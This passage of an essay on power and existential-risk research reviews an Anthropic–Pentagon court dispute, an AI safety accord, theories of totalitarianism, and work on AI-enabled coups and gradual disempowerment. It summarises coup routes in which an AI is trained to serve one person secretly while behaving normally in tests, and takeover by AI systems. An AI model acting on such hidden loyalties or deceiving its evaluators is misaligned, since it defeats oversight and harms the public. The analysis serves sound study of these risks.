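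Pluralists and structural theorists would both have expected the government to compromise with a rich, well-organised company in an industry it wanted to grow. That prediction failed. Structural theorists can reply that the Pentagon could use other developers, so the order threatened one company rather than investment in AI as a whole. This is plausible, but their theory would be unfalsifiable if they gave the same reply every time a government hurt a leading company.

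The scholars who start with war do much better here. Anthropic wanted a say in how the military would use force and watch the population, which is close to the centre of Weber's definition of the state. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the department's argument that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. A federal appeals court in Washington found this concern reasonable on 25 September and upheld one of the two designations by two to one. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent by the company.

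Public-choice economists have a different explanation, that officials were punishing a critic. Judges disagreed about whether this was the motive. In August, a California court had struck down the other designation, finding it an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The Washington court concluded that the order had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority traced the order to a contract term Anthropic had refused.

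The officials were protecting themselves from criticism if the California judge is right about the motive, or the state's control over its forces if the Washington majority is right. The Washington ruling is weaker evidence about motive than it looks, because the judges resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour on grounds of national security. Johnson hoped that judges would be less deferential. By November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

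The case also complicates Kemp's list of culprits, which includes both big tech and the military-industrial complex, because a technology company was trying to limit what the military could do. By Deudney's standard, its refusal was a small restraint on a very powerful state, and other companies may now hesitate to try the same. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. But a company's veto is an awkward restraint, because nobody elected Anthropic and a less scrupulous supplier could use the same leverage to demand money or favours.

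### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the ruling, President Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

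According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), at a later meeting with officials on 3 December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

Pluralists would expect an organised industry to get terms like these, and structural theorists would expect a government that depends on AI investment to offer them. Public-choice economists would recognise the appeal of a public ceremony whose drawbacks come later. All three theories can explain the accord, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the others.

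It is more of a problem for the scholars who start with war. They would expect officials to want control of a technology that may decide the balance of power, but officials let the companies hire their own auditors. Perhaps the officials thought strict control would slow the companies down and help foreign rivals. Competition between states would then explain both why a government seizes a dangerous technology and why it leaves one alone, so the scholars would need to say in advance which to expect.

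The accord and the Pentagon dispute together fit Coyne's suspicion of the state quite well. Within one week, the American government won a ruling against a company that had tried to limit military use of its models, and let six companies promise to supervise their own safety. It pushed harder to use a powerful technology than to restrain it. One administration's conduct over a few months can't establish a general rule, and Europe's powers over developers are evidence against one.

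Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If the government makes it binding over the companies' united opposition, pluralists and structural theorists will have made a wrong prediction outside military affairs too. If the companies ask for a binding rule because it would burden their smaller competitors, Stigler's theory will fit the accord much better than it fits the California case.

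## Tyranny as an existential catastrophe in the field's own work

The best evidence against the charge that existential-risk researchers neglect power is that they have written about tyranny for as long as the field has existed. Bostrom's 2002 paper has an entry called "Repressive totalitarian global regime". *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives only two examples of existential risk, human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism.

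### A single government for the world

Bostrom imagined two forms of lasting world tyranny. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement dominates the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion, so humanity never becomes posthuman. In the other, humanity is already posthuman, but an intolerant government permits very few of the good things that such a world could contain. A small group might set up the second regime by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

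Bostrom counts these regimes as existential catastrophes because of the future they prevent, and he says almost nothing about prisoners or secret police. His example of the first form is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which most people are content. A critic could fairly reply that he worried more about lost potential than about the abuse of power.

Three years later, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) described the structure that both regimes share. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, and that a good one could end arms races that independent states might never stop.

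If a singleton goes bad, though, so does the whole civilisation. When a country goes bad, other countries may invade it, some of its people may leave, and reformers may copy a more successful neighbour. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of these checks would work. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it as a precaution. But a bad singleton would have every reason to abolish them.

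### How the worst tyrannies ended

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan called "The totalitarian threat". Caplan defines totalitarian regimes as governments that try to remake human nature, usually through a single party, an official ideology and terror. The main ones killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but none stayed fully totalitarian for very long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to change or whether this was luck.

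The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy than he did. Caplan concludes that a less aggressive Hitler would probably have remained dictator for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

In the Soviet Union and China, the turning point was the leader's death. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The men who removed him were less critical of Stalin, but they grew old, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the struggle that followed Mao's death and soon handed farming back to private families in all but name.

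Caplan argues that these systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them, not because they didn't work. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The new leaders had lost faith partly because senior officials could see for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

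A totalitarian government therefore faces a dilemma. If it lets officials travel and borrow foreign ideas, some of its future leaders will become secret sceptics. If it closes the borders, its economy and army fall behind, until other countries can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan thinks the dilemma would disappear under a totalitarian world government, because its officials would have no other system to compare theirs with and no rival to keep up with. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would nearly remove it too.

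Two other cases complicate this account. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice, and Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland without becoming a reformer. His government has also survived next to a much richer South Korea. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge fell in 1979 to an invasion by Vietnam, itself a one-party communist state, so a rival can end a tyranny without being free.

### Which exits could technology close?

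In a blog post on Econlib (2005), Caplan had already summed up the technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". This leads him to a surprising view of surveillance. Better cameras and microphones would help the police to find dissidents, but he doubts that they would make a regime last much longer, since the Soviet government after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the real threat to such regimes comes from secret sceptics inside the party, whom better surveillance would do little to expose. (Deng's doubts were no great secret. The party purged him twice while Mao was alive, and Caplan thinks Mao could have made his system more likely to last by killing suspects like him.)

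Caplan worries more about technologies that would expose or prevent private doubts. Brain scans might one day identify sceptics before they were promoted. A government could use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the party, or breed obedient citizens, and psychiatric drugs might make everyone docile. Life extension would instead let the regime avoid a succession. He thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they could have stayed in peak condition.

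Weapons are a serious omission from Caplan's list. He relies on foreign armies to remove a closed regime that has fallen too far behind, but even a poor regime can make that extremely dangerous with a few nuclear warheads. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device two years before his chapter came out. Such regimes may therefore be getting harder for outsiders to remove, even without advances in brain science.

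Caplan and Bostrom also disagreed about how a world tyranny might begin. Bostrom had suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. He expected any world government to begin democratically and perhaps decay later. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups have since developed Bostrom's idea much further.

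### Do Caplan's numbers rest on evidence?

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand, at 5%. He also gave estimates for particular conditions:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
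| The same screening becomes available under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

By these figures, politics affects the risk much more than technology does. Government control of genetic screening roughly triples the risk, while reducing today's number of countries to one multiplies it by 250.

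Caplan's estimates seem to conflict with his forecast of world government. If a world with one country has a 25% chance of lasting tyranny, and the total risk is only 5%, then the chance of ending up with one country can't be more than 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. Yet Caplan also writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the total risk should be at least 12.5%. The claims could be consistent if most world governments would leave their members formally independent, but he doesn't say that they would.

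Caplan admits that his answer involves guesswork and that the regularities of social science are less exact and less enduring than those of physics. He also concedes that history offers very few cases, since the Soviet bloc collapses were so closely connected that they count as roughly one. No totalitarian government has ruled the world or lasted a thousand years. There is a good historical argument that a world of many countries is safer from lasting tyranny, but it doesn't support 25% over 10% or 60%. The largest gap is that Caplan never explains the most important step, how a democratic world government would turn totalitarian.

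He defends giving numbers anyway, arguing that they clarify a debate. He is right, since the conflict in his own estimates would have been hard to notice if he had called every risk "serious".

### Can a free people choose a dystopia?

A government might need very little terror to rule a docile population, as Caplan points out, because people would want to do what it asked. Ord has a category for a case like this. He divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds according to how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum's reference guide entry *Dystopia* sets these out.

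An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and the rest must endure, like the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. For example, every country might work its citizens to exhaustion because any country that eased off would lose to its rivals. Even the rulers might hate this arrangement, but none of them could end it alone. A desired dystopia is a terrible world that most of its inhabitants support.

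An undesired dystopia has no villain, so it counts against the complaint that the field blames everything on villains. It also makes it harder to judge a singleton, meaning a single world authority, because such an authority could end the ruinous competition but would remove the outside checks on an enforced dystopia.

Desired dystopias are more controversial. Suppose that nearly everyone on Earth, after open debate, votes to stop developing new technology, and that each generation freely votes the same way. Under Ord's scheme, this is a catastrophe if it locks them into a world with little or no value, even though they chose it. That depends on how much of the value of the future lies in technology.

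The category is still worth having because a contented majority can be badly wrong, especially about those who have no vote, such as animals on factory farms. A defender could also say that a people who gave up technology forever would eventually die in a natural disaster that they might have prevented. The voters could accept that argument without sharing any of Bostrom's hopes for posthuman life, but they could answer it by keeping only their telescopes and rockets. The main remaining objection would be that many people and achievements would never exist, which matters enormously to a total utilitarian and much less to most other people.

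The vote also locks nothing in if their grandchildren can reverse it. So Ord can consistently respect a pause, or even a very long series of pauses. He would have to call the choice a catastrophe only if it became permanent in practice and he thought most of what is valuable required technology. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers start with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which clearly include Orwell's world but not a peaceful world that has stopped inventing things.

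### Bad rulers and the people who let them in

Caplan looks at how a regime chooses its leaders, while Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, look at the leaders' characters. They argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. In their view, such rulers make wars more likely and, with advanced AI, could cause existential catastrophes directly. They therefore want tests for malevolence that people can't cheat. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions the possibility of making "non-malevolence" a condition of political office.

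Such a test would need to be extremely accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates for office are malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 9 malevolent candidates and about 50 harmless ones, so around 85% of the people it excludes will be harmless. Whoever runs the test could also misuse it. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals, and a government could use a malevolence test in much the same way to disqualify its opponents.

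A personality test also helps only if the people choosing a leader want to know the result. When President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, Hitler had already led a failed coup and published his hatreds in a book. The conservatives who arranged the appointment misjudged how well they could control him, and a test would have taught them little about that. Screening could still be useful for jobs where an independent body does the hiring, such as guarding a missile base, but it can't replace courts and elections that can stop a bad leader when screening fails.

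### Tyranny as an outcome, power as a cause

In most of this work, tyranny is a catastrophe that might happen to humanity. Kemp and other critics are concerned instead with how powerful organisations cause other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change. A researcher could rank world tyranny first among catastrophes and still never ask who profits from oil or builds the missiles.

Caplan does connect the two, arguing that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters because one man's quirks decide everything and subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But the same methods work well once the ruler takes a goal seriously, and Stalin got his atomic bomb remarkably fast. The EA Forum's entry on malevolence similarly calls it a "risk factor" that can lead to great-power conflict and weaker global coordination.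 But these arguments are about dictators, and they explain little about why elected governments keep thousands of warheads or why private companies compete to build dangerous AI. The work on tyranny therefore only partly answers the critics on who produces the risks.

Caplan's chapter is strongest as an answer to the critics' claim that the field has no theory of how states behave. It explains why officials serve a regime, when they stop believing in it, and how competition with other states forces it to change. This is a theory of the state, though a narrow one, and it appeared in one of the field's main reference books thirteen years before Cremer and Kemp released their preprint.

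His remedies are political too. He would leave new technologies such as genetic engineering to individuals while closely watching how governments use them, keep many governments in competition with one another, and teach people how centralised power led to mass murder. One author can't show what the field as a whole prefers, and there seems to be little later work. 80,000 Hours knew of very little on malevolent leaders. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which draws on Caplan and Ord, it was also unsure what useful work on that subject would look like. It did not think a permanent tyranny particularly likely, since a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad. That could justify a small effort, but it still leaves technical remedies with most of the attention.

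This literature doesn't help the defenders answer the claim that a narrow group decides for everyone, and the idea of a desired dystopia slightly weakens their position. If a few researchers can classify a world that nearly everyone wants as a catastrophe, it matters a great deal who they are.

Caplan agrees with the critics that the field's advice could strengthen dangerous powers. On Econlib in 2008, he warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. 80,000 Hours accepts a milder version of the claim, that a totalitarian movement might take over the institutions that monitor dangerous technologies. The field has therefore noticed this danger, and its own writers have given the critics good reasons to take it seriously.

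## Recent work on AI and the concentration of power

Caplan and Ord mostly asked what a lasting tyranny would look like and how long it might survive. Since 2025, researchers in the field have paid more attention to how a few people could gain that much power. They mainly worry that advanced AI could do the work of the many people whose cooperation rulers and companies now need.

80,000 Hours has quickly raised the priority it gives the topic. It now lists extreme power concentration as a core problem, alongside engineered pandemics and great-power conflict, and lists gradual disempowerment as an emerging priority. Rose Hadshar (2025) wrote the profile *Extreme power concentration*, which mentions only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk and, as of September 2025, one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Hadshar had also co-written the main paper on AI-enabled coups, so the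 profile isn't an independent endorsement of that paper's argument.

### Coups without accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to pay the soldiers, run the prisons and collect taxes. David Hume made much the same point in 1741, writing that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", because the governed always have more force.

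Late in the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote down the decree less than three hours later. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

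AI could remove this check in a few steps. AI systems first become able to do most of the work of soldiers, police and civil servants. Governments then adopt them, partly because they fear that rival governments will do so first. Whoever instructs the systems then no longer has to persuade anybody. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a very small group, or one person, could carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

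They describe three ways this could happen. In the simplest, a political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader rather than the law. If Yoon had sent robots built to obey the president, they would have carried out his orders at the Assembly without hesitation.

In the second route, someone at an AI company trains a system to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. He needs no official position until the day of the coup. The army buys the system, and the company uses it to help build later systems, which may inherit the hidden loyalty.

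In the third, a few people in a company or government keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design until they are strong enough to take over. This requires a large lead over everyone else. Such a lead might come from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

The South Korean case supports the premise, but it also shows how much a plotter would have to automate. Robots could have cleared the Assembly that night, but Yoon would still have needed judges, tax offices, banks and power stations to work under him the next morning. But 80,000 Hours points out that plotters in many countries have taken power with a few battalions because everyone else then went along with them. An automated coup would probably need far less technology in a country where people are used to giving in. Even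 then, the plotters would control only one state, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this could fall far short of controlling the world's future.

### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting a coup or otherwise trying to take it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence large institutions both explicitly, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because institutions need people to function. The implicit influence is easier to overlook. Wages account for about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending for about 70%, so companies mostly pay people to make things that people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who obey most laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested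 in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this implicit influence weakens. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't, and an army that insists on human soldiers may lose a war. Each decision to automate makes sense to whoever makes it, but together these decisions give institutions less and less reason to care what people want. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Much of the power could pass to the AI systems themselves rather than to a human elite.

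Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution corrects an unhealthy one, it can simply move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described another slow route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse permanently. In her scenario for 2040, fabricated videos have ruined public debate, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. This closely resembles the "boring" apocalypses of Liu and colleagues, with AI causing many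 of the weaknesses.

Society visibly breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in the milder version of gradual disempowerment it may look better than ever, with high growth, little crime and efficient public services. Gradual disempowerment is therefore hard to test, since a decade of stability would be evidence against Kasirzadeh's scenario but hardly any against Kulveit's. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it directly, for example by AI's share of GDP or the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These measures would at least show whether people are losing their economic role, but not whether they have lost any political influence as a result.

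### When AI companies pay the taxes

In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of American federal revenue. A hypothetical country illustrates the argument about taxes. It raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from companies. After two decades of automation, it still raises $100 billion, but $80 billion now comes from a handful of AI companies and $20 billion from workers.

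Suppose the government neglects its schools and hospitals so badly that workers' taxable income falls by a tenth. This would have cost the treasury $8 billion a year before automation, but costs only $2 billion afterwards. Meanwhile, if companies threaten to move a tenth of their taxable business abroad, they now put $8 billion at risk instead of $2 billion. The government has therefore lost most of its financial reason to look after workers and gained a strong one to please companies.

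80,000 Hours describes a scenario of this kind, in which AI companies supply most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models that run on the merging company's own technology then predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, and the proposal is quietly abandoned. The president's problem is similar to that of Fred Block's minister, who dropped a law for fear of frightening investors.

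No government depends on taxes from AI companies yet, so Kulveit and colleagues look to "rentier states", which fund themselves from sources such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of important groups and ignore the rest. Political scientists have studied such states for decades and disagree about whether oil harms democracy.

The best-known evidence that oil wealth hinders democracy comes from Michael Ross. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for strong security forces.

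Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing the Gulf monarchies with Denmark proves little, because the monarchies may have been autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. In general the countries did not, and some results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

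Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy changed in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. After many governments took control of their oil in that decade, they found, it did make autocracies less likely to become democracies.

Even the evidence on Ross's side of the dispute mostly shows that oil helps existing autocrats survive. It gives much less reason to think that oil endangers established democracies. Norway struck a large oil field in 1969, and it remains very democratic and still taxes its citizens heavily. A rich democracy that taxed AI profits might also stay democratic and keep taxing its citizens.

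The change in the 1970s also raises the question of who keeps the profits from AI. If governments do, they become less dependent on their citizens, as oil governments did. If companies keep most of the money, they gain influence over governments, which is closer to the merger story. Citizens could lose either way, but they would need to restrain governments in the first case and companies in the second.

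Another flaw in the oil comparison is that oil replaces tax revenue but not police officers or nurses. Norway has always needed its citizens' work, so its example doesn't show how it would treat them if it didn't. Qatar offers a better clue, because foreigners make up more than nine tenths of its workforce. The state still supports its citizens generously, while the migrants who do most of the work have almost no political rights.

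Qatar needs migrant labour in general, but it can send home any particular worker and hire another, so its example doesn't refute the idea that states serve the people whose labour they need. Workers gain influence when they are hard to replace, and AI could make nearly everyone as easy to replace as a migrant labourer in Doha. Qatar's comfortable citizens are a more encouraging example because they show that a government may treat people well without needing their work, though their rulers can also take back much of what they give.

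### Resistance, rivals and votes

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might help, such as people organising, striking and sometimes rioting when they lose their jobs or their privacy. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ. He thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of superhuman AI could disrupt society before the technology does, and calls this a "social singularity".

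The criticism is mostly fair, though slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does describe citizens resisting surveillance. In her account, however, the resistance only prompts more surveillance. The criticism also resembles Cremer and Kemp's complaint about researchers who treat technology as something that simply arrives.

Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less than he needs them to. When the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent in thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers did win limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but the studios still needed writers, so the strike cost them money. If AI could already have written the scripts, the studios could have waited. Resistance therefore has the best chance of working early, while people still have something to withhold. Jedlička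 could be right about the earlier decades and Kulveit about the later ones.

Laws and officials are another obstacle. Armies test weapons for years before buying them, and a plan to make those weapons loyal to one politician would have to get past lawyers, auditors and a legislature. 80,000 Hours accepts that existing institutions may be enough to prevent the misuse of large AI workforces. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices, finds the same weaknesses under different kinds of government, including gaps in oversight and largely symbolic safeguards. The systems did not have to be accurate or advanced to do harm. A democracy might therefore weaken its own checks with ordinary software long before anyone could automate an army.

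Competition between developers would make a coup harder, since a plotter with exclusive access needs a large lead. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through APIs. The market is concentrated, but three companies with similar models can still check one another. But competition drives gradual disempowerment, because it forces companies and armies to replace people with AI. A cautious monopoly might replace them more slowly, but it would also make a coup much easier. A competition policy that ignores either danger could easily worsen it.

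The case against gradual disempowerment is perhaps strongest on elections. Pensioners have mostly stopped working and would be of little use in a war, but democratic governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people who have no labour to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen an election in which almost no voter was economically necessary. 80,000 Hours adds that the economy might change so fast that a vote every few years would have little influence on it.

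All of this work has little direct evidence behind it, as its authors generally admit. Nobody has carried out a coup with an automated army, and labour's share of American GDP has been remarkably stable for over a century. Expert forecasts help very little. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of leading AI researchers who gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When the same survey asked about automating all human occupations, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Because the wording of the question moved the estimate by 69 years, governments can't use it to decide when to act.

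*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful standard for the evidence that is still missing. Concentrated power alone is not a catastrophe, so a convincing account has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* meets this standard quite well, because in its scenario AI replaces the soldiers who might have refused to take part. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a better explanation of why strikes and protests would fail than of why voters would be unable to correct the problem.

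### A borrowed theory of the state

This literature does much better than Bostrom's early papers at answering the charge that the field ignores power. It identifies who might abuse AI, including heads of government, generals and company executives, and gives a reason why governments have so far needed their people's consent.

Most of that reasoning comes from political science. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that rulers made concessions to the people whose taxes and military service they needed, and on Margaret Levi's point that even tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance. They then ask what happens if a technology removes the need for both. That is a good question, and political scientists had little reason to ask it before. The borrowing is also justified, since the critics had asked for this kind of political science.

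But this work borrows selectively from social science. Tilly and Levi explain why a state as a whole bargains with its people. They are less help in predicting which ministry would automate first, whether the generals would object to losing their soldiers, or when a legislature would intervene. Public-choice economists would expect fierce resistance from officials who stood to lose their jobs and budgets, which could delay the process for years. Davidson and colleagues look more closely at who commands whom within the state, but they focus mainly on what a plotter could do and less on when a parliament would let a president acquire an army loyal only to him.

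### Asking the powerful to restrain themselves

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to forbid the use of their systems for coups, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several parties. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that military AI should refuse to attack civilians and require several independent authorisations for extreme actions. The later profile, *Extreme power concentration*, also proposes protecting whistleblowers and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. It doesn't propose a ban on building superintelligence, and Cremer and Kemp have criticised similar omissions.

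Nearly all these measures rely on the companies and governments that might carry out the coup. One measure is for developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has shown how this could fail, because a developer can't make a government buy such a model.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people give them, does not solve this problem. It may make it worse, because a would-be dictator would not have to worry about a perfectly obedient AI turning on him. Auditing models for hidden goals is more clearly useful, since it could expose both a secret loyalty to a person and an aim that the AI developed by itself.

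Recent work offers a partial answer to the problem of self-restraint. 80,000 Hours argues that most powerful people would lose if someone else seized total control, so they have reason to restrain one another. A legislature need not be more virtuous than the president to insist on auditing the president's systems. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly looks for checks among citizens, states, businesses and AI systems. Deudney would recognise the idea as a form of negarchy. These checks could fail if the president's party controls the legislature, or if each side expects to win the struggle. 80,000 Hours also warns that closer government supervision of AI companies would make a coup by executives harder but a coup by officials easier.

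Mutual suspicion does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because nobody is plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control over institutions, but they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Whoever adopted such limits would face the drawbacks immediately. For example, a ministry that kept its human caseworkers to preserve citizens' influence over the state would have to explain the higher cost to those same citizens.

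## The defence of putting technical work first

Many longtermists think that most political remedies, such as those for gradual disempowerment, lack a plausible plan for carrying them out. They would direct money and talent first to specific scientific or engineering measures, such as better vaccines, safer laboratories and AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend. A person can support this policy, called technical prioritization, and still agree with the critics about who produces the risks. Kemp may be right that a few companies and armies create most of the danger, but a donor with a million dollars may be unable to do anything about those companies and armies.

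### What one more dollar can do

Effective altruists compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* treats such criteria as stand-ins for the real goal, which is cost-effectiveness. (Coefficient Giving is a large American funder that went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025.) In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the same criteria appear as scale, solvability and neglectedness. Effective altruists sometimes define them so that they multiply together:

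good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms on the right are, in order, scale, solvability and neglectedness. The percentages cancel, which leaves the good that one more dollar would do.

Economists call the value of one more unit "marginal", as opposed to average. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review of a book by the effective altruist William MacAskill, explains the difference with his example of doctors. The average doctor in a rich country helps save many lives, but one more would save few because there are already plenty. MacAskill estimates that a doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much.

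The same reasoning favours small fields over large ones. Suppose two problems are equally bad, and the world spends $10 million a year on one and $1 billion on the other. An extra $1 million increases the smaller budget by 10% and the larger by 0.1%, so if both problems were equally solvable, the money would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. But solvability can vary just as widely. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow. If the figure were 100% for the larger field and 1% for the smaller, the extra money would do as much good in either.

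This argument is about where the next dollar should go, though readers often mistake it for a view about how society should divide all its money. In 2021, defenders put philanthropic spending on climate change at $5 billion to $9 billion a year, compared with roughly $200 million for longtermist causes. They could consistently want governments to spend far more on climate change while giving their own next dollar to pandemic prevention. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* similarly warns readers that the problems everyone is already talking about probably aren't the ones where they can achieve the most.

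Importance needn't depend on Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population either. In his reply to Torres, Belfield argued that the case for longtermism survives even if humanity never leaves Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammal species. He added that the probabilities are probably not tiny, since Ord puts the total risk at about one in six. But Belfield shares Ord's method and still disagreed with him about how to rank climate change, nuclear weapons and collapse.

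Nothing in the formula favours science over politics, but it suits problems that people can solve a little at a time, and political progress often comes all at once. A bill with 49 votes out of 100 usually changes nothing until it gains two more. *Evaluation Frameworks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the framework a useful guide but adds that it doesn't match reality. A better method for a bill is to multiply the chance that extra work will tip the vote by what the law would achieve. To conclude that technical work should come first, defenders also have to make assumptions about what politics can achieve.

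### Fixes that any government would need

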